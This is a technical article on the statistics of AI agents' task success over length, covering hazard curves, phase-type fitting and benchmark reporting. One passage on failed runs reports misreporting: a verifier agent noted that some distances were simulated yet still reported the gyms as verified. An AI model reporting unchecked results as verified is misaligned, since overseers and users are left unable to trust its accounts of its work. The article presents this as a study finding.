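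Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a similar model and expressed each task's difficulty as the length of an equally hard typical task. A sizeable share of tasks were as hard as typical tasks 22 times their length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon is 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only 0.8 minutes on tasks chosen at random, because unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate more than unusually easy ones raise it.

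The true spread in difficulty is probably smaller, because Moss treats the recorded human times as exact and so counts any error in them as variation in difficulty. A statistician who works with METR points out in a comment on the post that many of those times are estimates. The statistician's own model uses only timed tasks to calculate horizons, and its 80% horizons for recent models are about twice METR's, whereas Moss's are far below METR's. Whether the spread comes from real variation in difficulty or from errors in recorded length matters less for the shape of the hazard. Both make the pooled hazard fall, and neither means that an agent's own risk of failure falls as it works.

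A short calculation shows how strongly this spread can affect the shape of the curve. Suppose that on tasks of typical difficulty for their length, success follows a log-logistic curve with slope β. If the logarithm of equivalent length varies with standard deviation s, the pooled curve is approximately log-logistic with slope

β / √(1 + πβ²s²/8).

With β = 2 and a typical spread of a factor of five (s = ln 5), the pooled slope is 0.89. This is below 1, so the pooled hazard falls at every length, even though the hazard on tasks of typical difficulty rises up to the 50% horizon.

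### Evidence that errors raise later risk

The experiments in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* remove differences between tasks. A model receives a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. On every turn it gets one word and must add that word's number to a running total. Each turn is equally difficult, and all but the smallest models are nearly perfect on the first. Even so, the best model in this part of the study, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

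The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy on turn 100. The largest models were nearly perfect when the history was correct, but became less accurate as the share of errors increased. In the formula for λ′(t), the variance between tasks is zero here and the change within runs is positive.

The result may not carry over to current agents, most of which reason before they act. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were just as accurate on turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. In models without reasoning, deleting the earlier history reduced the effect, and asking them to check their own answers did not fully remove it. But in this task, a wrong total does not make the next addition harder. A coding agent that builds on an undetected bug faces a different problem, and reasoning about the next step may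 not solve it.

The Toolathlon study measures something similar in realistic work, without inserting errors. It counts a tool call as off-path if fewer than half of the successful runs by other model families used that tool. The 22.7-point rise in the chance of a second off-path call, described earlier, was larger in failed runs (24.7 points) than in successful ones (20.7 points).

In one example, the model GLM-4.6 had to create a milestone on GitHub. It finished one run in six steps. In another, it began with the same five steps, then used a different tool to fetch a page, made 32 more off-path calls and never wrote the file it needed.

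This evidence is weaker than the evidence from inserted errors. An off-path call isn't necessarily a mistake, since a less common route can also work. The analysis compares calls within the same run, which removes stable differences between runs, but the situation can change partway through. For instance, if a website stops responding, an agent may need several unusual calls in a row, even though the first doesn't cause the rest.

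*Capable but Unreliable* also finds no clear difference in path-following between successful and failed runs of the same task until about three-quarters of the way through. It concludes that runs drift off course gradually rather than through a single early mistake. The timing is uncertain because it is measured as a share of each run's final length. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues show that measuring this way leaks information about the end of a run into its earlier part. One predictor of failure scored 0.63 at the 25% mark but only 0.57 at a fixed turn, when it had seen about as much of the run.

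Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested how well failure can be predicted partway through a run. They measured how often a predictor gave a failed run a higher risk than a successful run by the same agent on the same task, so guessing would score 0.5. For coding runs by three Llama 3 models, the score was 0.52 after two turns, 0.54 after five, 0.60 after ten and 0.65 after twenty. For the stronger Qwen3-Coder, it stayed close to 0.5 throughout the first twenty turns. When they compared the Llama runs across different tasks, predicting from each agent's failure rate on each task scored 0.945 without using any information from the run.

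If agents often chose a hopeless plan at the start, the first few turns should predict failure better than they do. The weak early signal suggests that runs of the same task start out much alike and that the failing ones go wrong later, although the predictors may have missed subtle signs.

It also suggests that knowing which tasks are hard is more useful than watching for signs that a run will fail. When the researchers replayed recorded runs with a budget of 2 million tokens, a policy that favoured tasks the agent was likely to solve with few tokens completed 162 tasks, compared with 53 for a policy that took tasks in turn. In a separate comparison on 250 tasks, stopping runs that looked likely to fail did no better than taking tasks in turn. Early stopping would have needed a score of at least 0.84 to improve on choosing tasks well.

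**Faults in failed runs.** The study by Wang and colleagues traces errors through whole runs. They could measure position in steps for 88 of the 95 failed runs, and in those the median fault entered 18% of the way through. In 68 of the 95, the record contradicted the mistaken belief before the run failed, but agents acted on the contradiction in only seven. Some agents noted the problem and carried on, including a verifier that remarked that distances to some gyms were simulated but still reported the gyms as verified. Four responses removed part of the faulty state, and none removed all of it.

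The researchers selected only failed runs, which partly explains why the sample contains no successful repairs. To estimate a hazard, they would also need to know how many runs reached each point without a fault.

First faults can come early even when the risk of error is constant throughout a run. If errors arrived at a constant rate averaging 3.7 per run, the median first error would come 18% of the way through. But about 90% of runs with one error would then have a second, and Wang and colleagues recorded an independent second fault that contributed to the failure in only 36% of runs. A constant rate low enough to match that figure would put the median first fault about 40% of the way through. Faults therefore seem to cluster early in this sample, which gives some support to the idea that the risk of new errors falls during a run. The support is limited because the annotator, a language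 model, may have missed later faults once a run had already gone wrong.

Some failures had little to do with the agent's work. In 26 of the 58 runs of one system in the source collection, a content filter stopped the agent that coordinated the others. In 25 of those 26 runs, the surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written.

### Does splitting a task among fresh agents hurt?

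A falling hazard may seem to be a reason not to divide a long task among several agents, because each new agent would start at the high initial hazard, which a single agent goes through only once.

On a Weibull curve with k = 0.6, which is the bottom of Hamilton's range for leading models, a single agent has a 20% chance of completing a task four times as long as the 50% horizon. If four fresh agents each do a quarter of the task, each has a 50% chance, and all four succeed only 6% of the time.

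This calculation is correct if tasks are alike and the hazard falls within each run. If the hazard falls because tasks differ, the calculation is wrong, because it assigns every quarter the average success rate for tasks of that length, and the quarters of a hard task are likely to be hard too. If a task has a constant hazard R throughout, a fresh agent completes one quarter with probability e^(−R·T50), and four agents complete all four quarters with probability e^(−4R·T50), the same as for a single agent. A mix of tasks with different constant hazards can produce the same Weibull curve, and splitting each task then makes no difference.

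If risk rises within runs, splitting the task among fresh agents lowers the total hazard. In the earlier example, where each run's hazard doubles with every T50 of work, a single agent accumulates a total hazard of 2⁴ − 1 = 15 on an average task of this length, while four fresh agents accumulate 1 each, or 4 in total.

| What happens to risk | One agent | Four fresh agents |
|---|---|---|
| Falls within each run; tasks are alike | 20% | 6% |
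| Stays constant within each run; tasks differ | 20% | 20% |
| Doubles within each run every T50; tasks differ | 6% | 20% |

The claim that splitting must hurt therefore depends on the first row, which has the least support. Repeated runs show large differences between tasks, and the inserted errors show that risk rises within runs, at least for models that don't reason first. The main evidence for the first row is that faults cluster early in the failed runs.

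All three rows assume that each agent hands over its work perfectly. In ten of the runs Wang and colleagues studied, the trouble began when a managing agent gave its team a garbled or different version of the task. A fresh agent may also inherit the mistake that splitting is meant to avoid passing on. Judging by the annotations, returning the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would probably have repeated it.

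Checks between the parts can make splitting worthwhile even if risk does fall within runs. Suppose a task is four T50s long, a reliable test shows whether each quarter is correct, and agents redo only the quarters that fail. Each quarter needs two attempts on average, so the whole task takes about eight T50s of work. A single agent attempting the whole task spends four T50s on each attempt and succeeds about one time in five, so each success takes about twenty T50s of work.

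The system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* combined very small subtasks with error correction, so its success doesn't show the effect of splitting alone. Researchers could measure that effect by giving the same long tasks to single agents and to relays of fresh agents, with no checks between the parts. They would need to run the relays on the parts of each long task, because using success rates from unrelated short tasks would repeat the error in the original calculation.

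## Fitting a phase-type curve to pass-fail results and testing it

A benchmark run normally shows whether the agent passed, but not when it failed. Statisticians call such results current status data. In the definition given in *Nonparametric Least Squares Estimators for Interval Censoring* (Groeneboom, 2025), each subject has an unseen failure time X, and an observer checks once, at time T, whether X has passed. *The nonparametric bootstrap for the current status model* (Groeneboom and Hendrickx, 2017) mentions clinical trials in which the test is destructive, so doctors can check each patient only once.

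For an agent, T is the task length. A pass at length t means that the agent would have failed after t, and a fail means that it failed before t.

### The likelihood

Suppose task i has length tᵢ and the agent passes sᵢ of its nᵢ runs. If the runs are independent, the log-likelihood of a success curve S is

ℓ = Σ [sᵢ log S(tᵢ) + (nᵢ − sᵢ) log(1 − S(tᵢ))].

A phase-type curve has the form S(t) = αe^(At)**1**, where α is the start vector and A is the rate matrix. Fitting the curve means finding the α and A that maximize ℓ.

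The current status model assumes that the time to failure, T, is independent of the task length, X. For agents, this means that long and short tasks must have the same mix of risks per human-minute. If long tasks are harder per minute, the fitted curve still describes success against task length, but not the time to failure on any fixed set of tasks.

A pass-fail result carries less information than an exact failure time. For estimating a constant hazard λ from a task of length t, it carries x²/(eˣ − 1) times as much, where x = λt. This ratio is 0.48 at the 50% horizon, peaks at 0.65 on tasks where the agent succeeds about 20% of the time, and is 0.01 on tasks with a 99% success rate.

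Researchers can avoid this loss when logs record when each run failed. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* records the exact step at which each of 14,025 runs ended early, out of 84,540 in total. The others lasted all 20 steps. It can therefore use Kaplan–Meier curves, the standard way to estimate survival when some runs have not failed by the end of the observation.

### Why the standard algorithm needs changing

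Asmussen, Nerman and Olsson (1996), in *Fitting Phase-Type Distributions via the EM Algorithm*, treat the chain's path as missing data. If an observer could see every path, estimation would only require counting:

- the chance of starting in state i is the share of runs that start there;
- the rate of moving from i to j is the number of such moves divided by the total time spent in i;
- the exit rate from i is the number of absorptions from i divided by the same total time.

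Real data contain only the absorption times. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm therefore calculates the expected value of each count, given those times and the current parameters. It then updates the parameters as if the expected counts had been observed, and repeats. The likelihood never falls from one round to the next.

With pass-fail data, the expected counts have to be conditional on failure before t or after t. The doctoral thesis *EM Estimation in Phase Type Models* (1995) extended the algorithm to failure times known only to lie in some interval, and *Fitting inhomogeneous phase-type distributions to data* gives the formulas. If Sᵢ(t) is survival from state i, the probability that a run started in i is

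αᵢSᵢ(t)/S(t) after a pass, and αᵢ(1 − Sᵢ(t))/(1 − S(t)) after a fail.

Some methods for censored data do not cover this case. For example, the algorithm in *Multi-Absorbing Phase-Type Distributions for Right-Censored Competing Risks Data* accepts exact failure times and runs that were still going when observation stopped, but not failures that happened at an unknown earlier time.

Even with a single rate, EM is also slower on pass-fail data than on known failure times, where one update reaches the best fit. If m is the current estimate of mean life, the expected life of a run is t + m after a pass and m − t/(e^(t/m) − 1) after a fail, and the new estimate is the average over all runs. Suppose an agent passes half its runs on one-hour tasks. The best-fitting mean life is then 60/ln 2, or about 87 minutes. Starting from 50 minutes, the first three updates give 67, 76 and 81 minutes, each closing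 about half the remaining gap.

Larger chains are harder to fit. Even with known failure times, Asmussen and colleagues ran 1,000 to 10,000 iterations of their algorithm for their examples. The algorithm could also stop at different curves depending on its starting values, as it did with a three-phase model of telephone call lengths.

For a curve with up to about four parameters, it is simpler to maximise ℓ with a general-purpose optimiser than with EM. The optimiser needs only S(t), whereas each EM round also needs integrals of matrix exponentials. Using the logarithms of the rates and the log-odds of the shares as parameters keeps the rates positive and the shares between 0 and 1, and trying several starting points reduces the risk of settling on a local maximum. METR's tasks range from one second to 30 hours, a factor of about 100,000, so a program for larger chains should calculate e^(At)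 for a short time and square it repeatedly.

EM is still useful for a larger chain whose structure is chosen in advance. A rate that starts at zero stays at zero, as *matrixdist* notes for its own implementation, so the fit cannot add transitions that the modeller has ruled out.

### A ladder of models

The simplest chains have short formulas, and three other curves provide useful comparisons.

| Model | Success curve | Parameters |
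|---|---|---|
| One rate | e^(−λt) | 1 |
| Two stages in series | (λ₂e^(−λ₁t) − λ₁e^(−λ₂t)) / (λ₂ − λ₁) | 2 |
| Two parallel rates | pe^(−λ₁t) + (1 − p)e^(−λ₂t) | 3 |
| Two parallel rates and a never-failing share | π + (1 − π)[pe^(−λ₁t) + (1 − p)e^(−λ₂t)] | 4 |
| Weibull | exp(−(t/s)ᵏ) | 2 |
| Log-logistic | 1/(1 + (t/T50)^β) | 2 |
| Free monotone curve | any curve that never rises | up to one per task length |

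The first three models belong to one family,

S(t) = ce^(−λ₁t) + (1 − c)e^(−λ₂t), with λ₁ < λ₂.

The hazard falls when c is between 0 and 1, is constant at c = 1, and rises when c is above 1. The upper limit of c is λ₂/(λ₂ − λ₁), where the chain is two stages in series. A modeller can therefore fit the whole two-phase family at once and read the direction of the hazard from c, as with k in a Weibull fit.

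Fitting the full two-phase matrix would add nothing, since only 2p − 1 numbers affect the curve of a chain with p phases.

The **free monotone curve** assumes only that success never rises with task length. Groeneboom shows that the maximum-likelihood version is the same as isotonic regression, the non-rising curve with the smallest squared error. The calculation sorts the tasks by length and averages neighbouring results that are in the wrong order until none are. For example, Khanal and colleagues' results for Llama 3.3 70B, in order of task length, were 74.7%, 44.4%, 37.4% and 54.5%. The last two are in the wrong order and average 46.0%. That is above 44.4%, so the last three groups merge, and the curve is 74.7% for the first group and 45.4% for the other three.

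This curve has the highest likelihood any non-rising curve can have on the same data, so it shows how much a simpler model's fit could improve. It cannot be used to extrapolate beyond the task lengths in the data.

*A Weibull mixture cure frailty model for high-dimensional covariates* describes the usual evidence in medicine for a group that never fails as a long, steady plateau in the survival curve after long follow-up. Agent data rarely include tasks long enough to show such a plateau. Suppose that in one model 20% of tasks never fail, in another 22% have a half-life of 200 hours, and in both the remaining tasks have all failed by ten hours. The two success curves differ by at most 1.3 percentage points between 10 and 30 hours, but at 1,000 hours success is 20% in the first model and 0.7% in the second.

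*No cure for cure models* adds that a model with unobserved differences between individuals cannot be identified without covariates (recorded facts about each individual). This is true even when doctors know the failure times. For agents, the most useful extra information is repeated runs on the same task.

In this invented example, an agent attempts 40 tasks at each of five lengths, once per task. It passes 38 at 2 minutes, 35 at 8 minutes, 28 at 30 minutes, 18 at 2 hours and 8 at 8 hours. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is twice the number of parameters minus twice the log-likelihood, and lower is better.

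| Model | Log-likelihood | AIC | 50% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rate | −105.3 | 212.6 | 125 min | 109 s |
| Two stages in series | −105.3 | 214.6 | 125 min | 109 s |
| Two parallel rates | −95.2 | 196.3 | 91 min | 34 s |
| Weibull (k = 0.60) | −95.2 | 194.4 | 107 min | 5 s |
| Log-logistic (β = 0.80) | −95.0 | 194.0 | 89 min | 17 s |
| Free monotone curve | −95.0 | – | between 30 and 120 min | under 2 min |

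The best fit of the series model makes one stage infinitely fast, which reduces it to the one-rate model. The three curves with a falling hazard fit almost as well as any non-rising curve could. Their 50% horizons differ by about 20%, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of more than six.

### When to stop adding phases

Statistical theory gives little help in choosing the number of phases. Asmussen and colleagues hold it fixed and only suggest AIC for comparing choices. The 2026 paper on multi-absorbing distributions also leaves the choice to the user.

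The free monotone curve sets an upper limit on the log-likelihood. In the example, the model with two parallel rates comes within 0.2 of that limit, so adding a never-failing share can raise the log-likelihood by at most 0.2, but AIC requires a gain of at least 1 for each extra parameter. A model with three phases would have five parameters, as many as there are task lengths.

The usual likelihood-ratio test is unreliable for comparing a one-rate model with a two-rate model. If one rate is correct, the second group's share is zero and its rate can take any value, which violates the assumptions behind the standard significance thresholds. A modeller can instead simulate many datasets from the fitted one-rate curve, fit both models to each, and count how often the second rate improves the likelihood by at least as much as it does on the real data.

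AIC treats every result as independent, which is a problem for agent data because results from the same task, or from tasks of the same kind, are correlated.

### Related tasks and repeated runs

METR's suite has about 80 task families, each containing between 1 and 20 similar tasks. In its likelihood, METR uses each task's observed success rate, so a task doesn't count for more because the agent attempted it more often. It then multiplies each task's term by

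1/√(number of tasks in the family).

A family of 16 tasks thus has the same total weight as four single-task families, a compromise between counting every task equally and every family equally. METR found that dropping the weights changed its horizons by less than 10%. A weighted likelihood doesn't have the scale that AIC assumes, which is another reason to judge models on held-out tasks.

METR computes confidence intervals by resampling task families with replacement, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task. It recalculates the weights and refits the curve for each new dataset. The intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction from the estimated horizon. Resampling single runs would make the intervals too narrow, because it would treat similar tasks as independent evidence.

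A modeller using a phase-type curve should calculate uncertainty intervals for success rates and horizons rather than for the entries of the matrix A. Many matrices give the same curve, so intervals for the entries would mostly reflect that ambiguity. The 1995 thesis likewise derives standard errors for quantities the data can identify, such as the probability of failure by a given time.

Groeneboom and Hendrickx explain that directly resampling the data gives invalid intervals for the free monotone curve, however large the sample. They prove that the same resampling works if one smooths the curve first, though the intervals must still allow for bias from the smoothing. The unsmoothed curve's error also shrinks slowly, as n^(−1/3), where n is the number of results. Halving the error takes eight times as many results, compared with about six times for the smoothed curve and four times for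 a correct model with a fixed number of parameters.

Eight attempts at one task give much less information about the average success rate than one attempt at each of eight tasks. If outcomes on the same task have correlation c, the eight attempts are equivalent to 8/(1 + 7c) independent ones. GPT-5's results near its 50% horizon imply a correlation of roughly 0.6, so eight attempts are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. One of METR's alternative models allows for such correlation but fixes it at 0.1, which would make them equivalent to 4.7.

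The model with two parallel rates has two versions, and repeated runs distinguish them. Each new run may draw its rate at random, or the rate may belong to the task. Suppose the two rates give success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at some length, and half of draws or tasks have each. The success curve is at 50% either way. If each run draws afresh, the chance of eight passes in eight attempts is 0.5⁸, or 0.4%. If the rate belongs to the task, it is ½(0.9⁸ + 0.1⁸), or 21.5%. In the second version, the likelihood of all the runs on a task is

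Σⱼ pⱼ Sⱼ(t)ˢ(1 − Sⱼ(t))ⁿ⁻ˢ,

where pⱼ is the share of tasks of type j and Sⱼ is their success curve. Both versions have three parameters, so their likelihoods are directly comparable.

METR's method of leaving out one task family at a time and predicting its results also works for phase-type curves. Leaving out single tasks would make the test too easy, because the model could be fitted to near-copies of the left-out task. The logistic curve with a shared slope is a sensible baseline because it predicted best in METR's comparison.

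### Allowing for errors in human times

Errors in task length belong in the likelihood too. If the true length is te^ε, where ε is random error, the chance of success on a task recorded as t is

E[S(te^ε)],

the average over the possible errors. A modeller can use METR's standard deviations for ε: 1.05 for an expert's estimate, and 0.78/√n for a task with n successful human timings.

Suppose an agent has a constant hazard and attempts tasks whose recorded length is a tenth of its 50% horizon. It would succeed 93.3% of the time if the recorded lengths were exact, but only 89.7% if they were expert estimates, because some tasks would be much longer than recorded. Someone who fitted a curve without accounting for the error in the estimates would attribute the extra failures to a higher hazard on short tasks.

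All runs of a task share the same true length, so with repeated runs, the joint probability of the task's results must be averaged over the possible true lengths, instead of averaging each run's probability separately. The size of the error in recorded length should be estimated from the human timings. Length errors are hard to separate from real differences in difficulty using the agent's results, because both make the hazard per recorded minute vary more between tasks.

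This correction assumes that errors are equally likely in either direction. METR points out that the longest recorded lengths are probably overestimates, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. A modeller should therefore also refit the curve with task length capped. When METR capped it at eight hours, recent models' 50% horizons fell by 10–15%.

### What extrapolation costs

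The uncertainty grows quickly outside the range of the data. The following curves all have a 50% horizon of 10 hours:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3.2 hours | 8.7 min | 52 s |
| Log-logistic, β = 1 | 2.5 hours | 6.1 min | 36 s |
| Two parallel rates | 1.5 hours | 3.2 min | 19 s |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.73 | 1.5 hours | 69 s | 2.9 s |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 1.5 hours | 31 s | 0.7 s |

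In the two-rate curve, a quarter of tasks have a half-life of about 1.1 hours and the rest about 17 hours.

The 99% horizons of the Weibull and the log-logistic with β = 1 differ by a factor of 12. Ord reports a factor of 20 for the fitted curves, and a k of 0.56 instead of 0.6 would be enough to produce that. Hamilton reports gaps of 10 and 100 but labels both as the 99.9% horizon; the smaller one presumably refers to 99%. The gap at 99.9% in the table is about 54, so the three sets of figures are broadly consistent.

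Much of the gap comes from the curves' different steepness. The log-logistic with β = 1 has a considerably longer 80% horizon than the Weibull. Lowering β to 0.73 makes the two agree at both 50% and 80%, and the gap at 99% shrinks to a factor of about two. A well-measured 80% horizon would therefore remove a lot of the uncertainty, but not all of it. The two-rate curve also agrees at both points, yet its 99% horizon is six times the Weibull's.

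That difference comes from the hazard near zero. A finite continuous-time chain starts with a finite hazard, so halving the length of a very short task roughly halves its failure rate. A Weibull hazard with k below 1 is infinite at zero, so the failure rate falls more slowly as tasks get shorter. With k = 0.6, halving the length cuts the failure rate by only about a third.

Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he concludes that 99% horizons are very uncertain. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing the curves at failure rates near 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, ideally independent ones. Even that seems low, because 20,000 tasks with a failure rate of 0.01% would produce only two failures on average.

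Some comparisons need fewer tasks. On 31-second tasks, the Weibull in the table predicts 1% failures and the log-logistic with β = 1 predicts 0.09%. If an agent passed 300 independent tasks of this length without a failure, that would be fairly strong evidence against the Weibull. Separating the Weibull from the log-logistic with β = 0.73, which predicts 0.56% failures, would take about 3,500 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, while METR's whole suite has about 230.

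Adding tasks helps only if they are sound. If 0.5% of tasks were broken, their failures would be almost as common as those the second comparison has to detect. METR tried a 99.5% reliability ceiling, which is one way to model such failures, but with that ceiling there is no 99.9% horizon.

### Testing a chain with named states

Fitting a chain to pass-fail results tests only its success curve. If the modeller names the states, for example as planning or running a test, the chain also makes predictions about the agent's logs. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* introduces TraceToChain, a program that fits and tests chains with named states.

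The program turns each logged step into a list of features, such as the type of tool and whether the step is a retry. It groups similar steps into states, then counts the moves between states and the exits to success and failure. It adds one to the count for every possible move or exit so that no probability is zero, then divides by each state's total to get the probabilities.

That addition matters when failures are rare. In a chain with five transient states, each state has seven possible destinations. If agents visited a state 100 times without failing, the addition gives that state a failure chance of 1/107 per step, or about 0.9%, which is twice the settled hazard in the running example. A model of long tasks needs far more data or a much smaller addition.

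TraceToChain accepts a chain only if it passes two tests. The first, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares the finish times of successful runs with those the chain predicts. The second tests for memory by using AIC to compare the chain with a second-order chain, in which the next state depends on the previous two.

The paper applies both tests to simulated logs. When the logs came from an ordinary five-state chain, the combined procedure accepted all 30 collections. When they came from a second-order chain, the timing test rejected none of the 15 collections, while the memory test rejected all of them. A good fit to the absorption times is therefore weak evidence that a process is Markov.

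The memory test could easily miss real memory in a small set of logs. With five states, a second-order chain has 150 free probabilities and an ordinary one has 30, so the second-order chain has the lower AIC only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 120. The timing test uses only successful runs. A chain with the right success times and the wrong failure times could pass both tests, so anyone modelling the hazard should repeat the timing test on failed runs.

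For each of seven agent frameworks, the paper then simulated 400 runs, fitted a chain to half of them and tested its predictions on the other half. The predicted probability of success within a given number of steps differed from the held-out value by at most 0.053, and the lowest p-value on the timing test was 0.776. With 200 runs in each half, chance alone can produce differences of about 0.05, so the fit was about as good as this amount of data could show.

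All seven collections were simulated from absorbing chains with some noise added, so the result shows that TraceToChain can recover a chain when one exists, but not that real agents are Markov. Applying the same test to real benchmark runs requires step-by-step logs with consistently defined features, and the paper leaves this to future work.

A stricter test would be to estimate the chain from logs of short tasks, calculate its success curve, and compare that curve with pass rates on longer tasks. Because the long tasks would not be used in the fit, a wrong choice of states would be easier to detect.

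### What to report

A report of a fitted curve should include:

- the number of tasks, families and runs per task, the range of task lengths, and how many lengths are estimates;
- the likelihood, including any weights, and how it treats repeated runs of the same task;
- every curve compared, with its parameter count, its log-likelihood beside that of the free monotone curve, and its score on held-out families;
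- the number of starting points, and whether they led to the same curve;
- intervals for success rates and horizons from resampling whole families;
- the results with and without a correction for errors in human times, and with and without failures on very easy tasks;
- for any horizon outside the range of the data, the values from all the curves that fit about equally well.

If the states have names, the report should also include:

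- the features and the number of states;
- the results of the timing and memory tests, including the timing of failed runs;
- the number of observed failures and the size of any smoothing;
- whether the logs came from real agents or a simulation.
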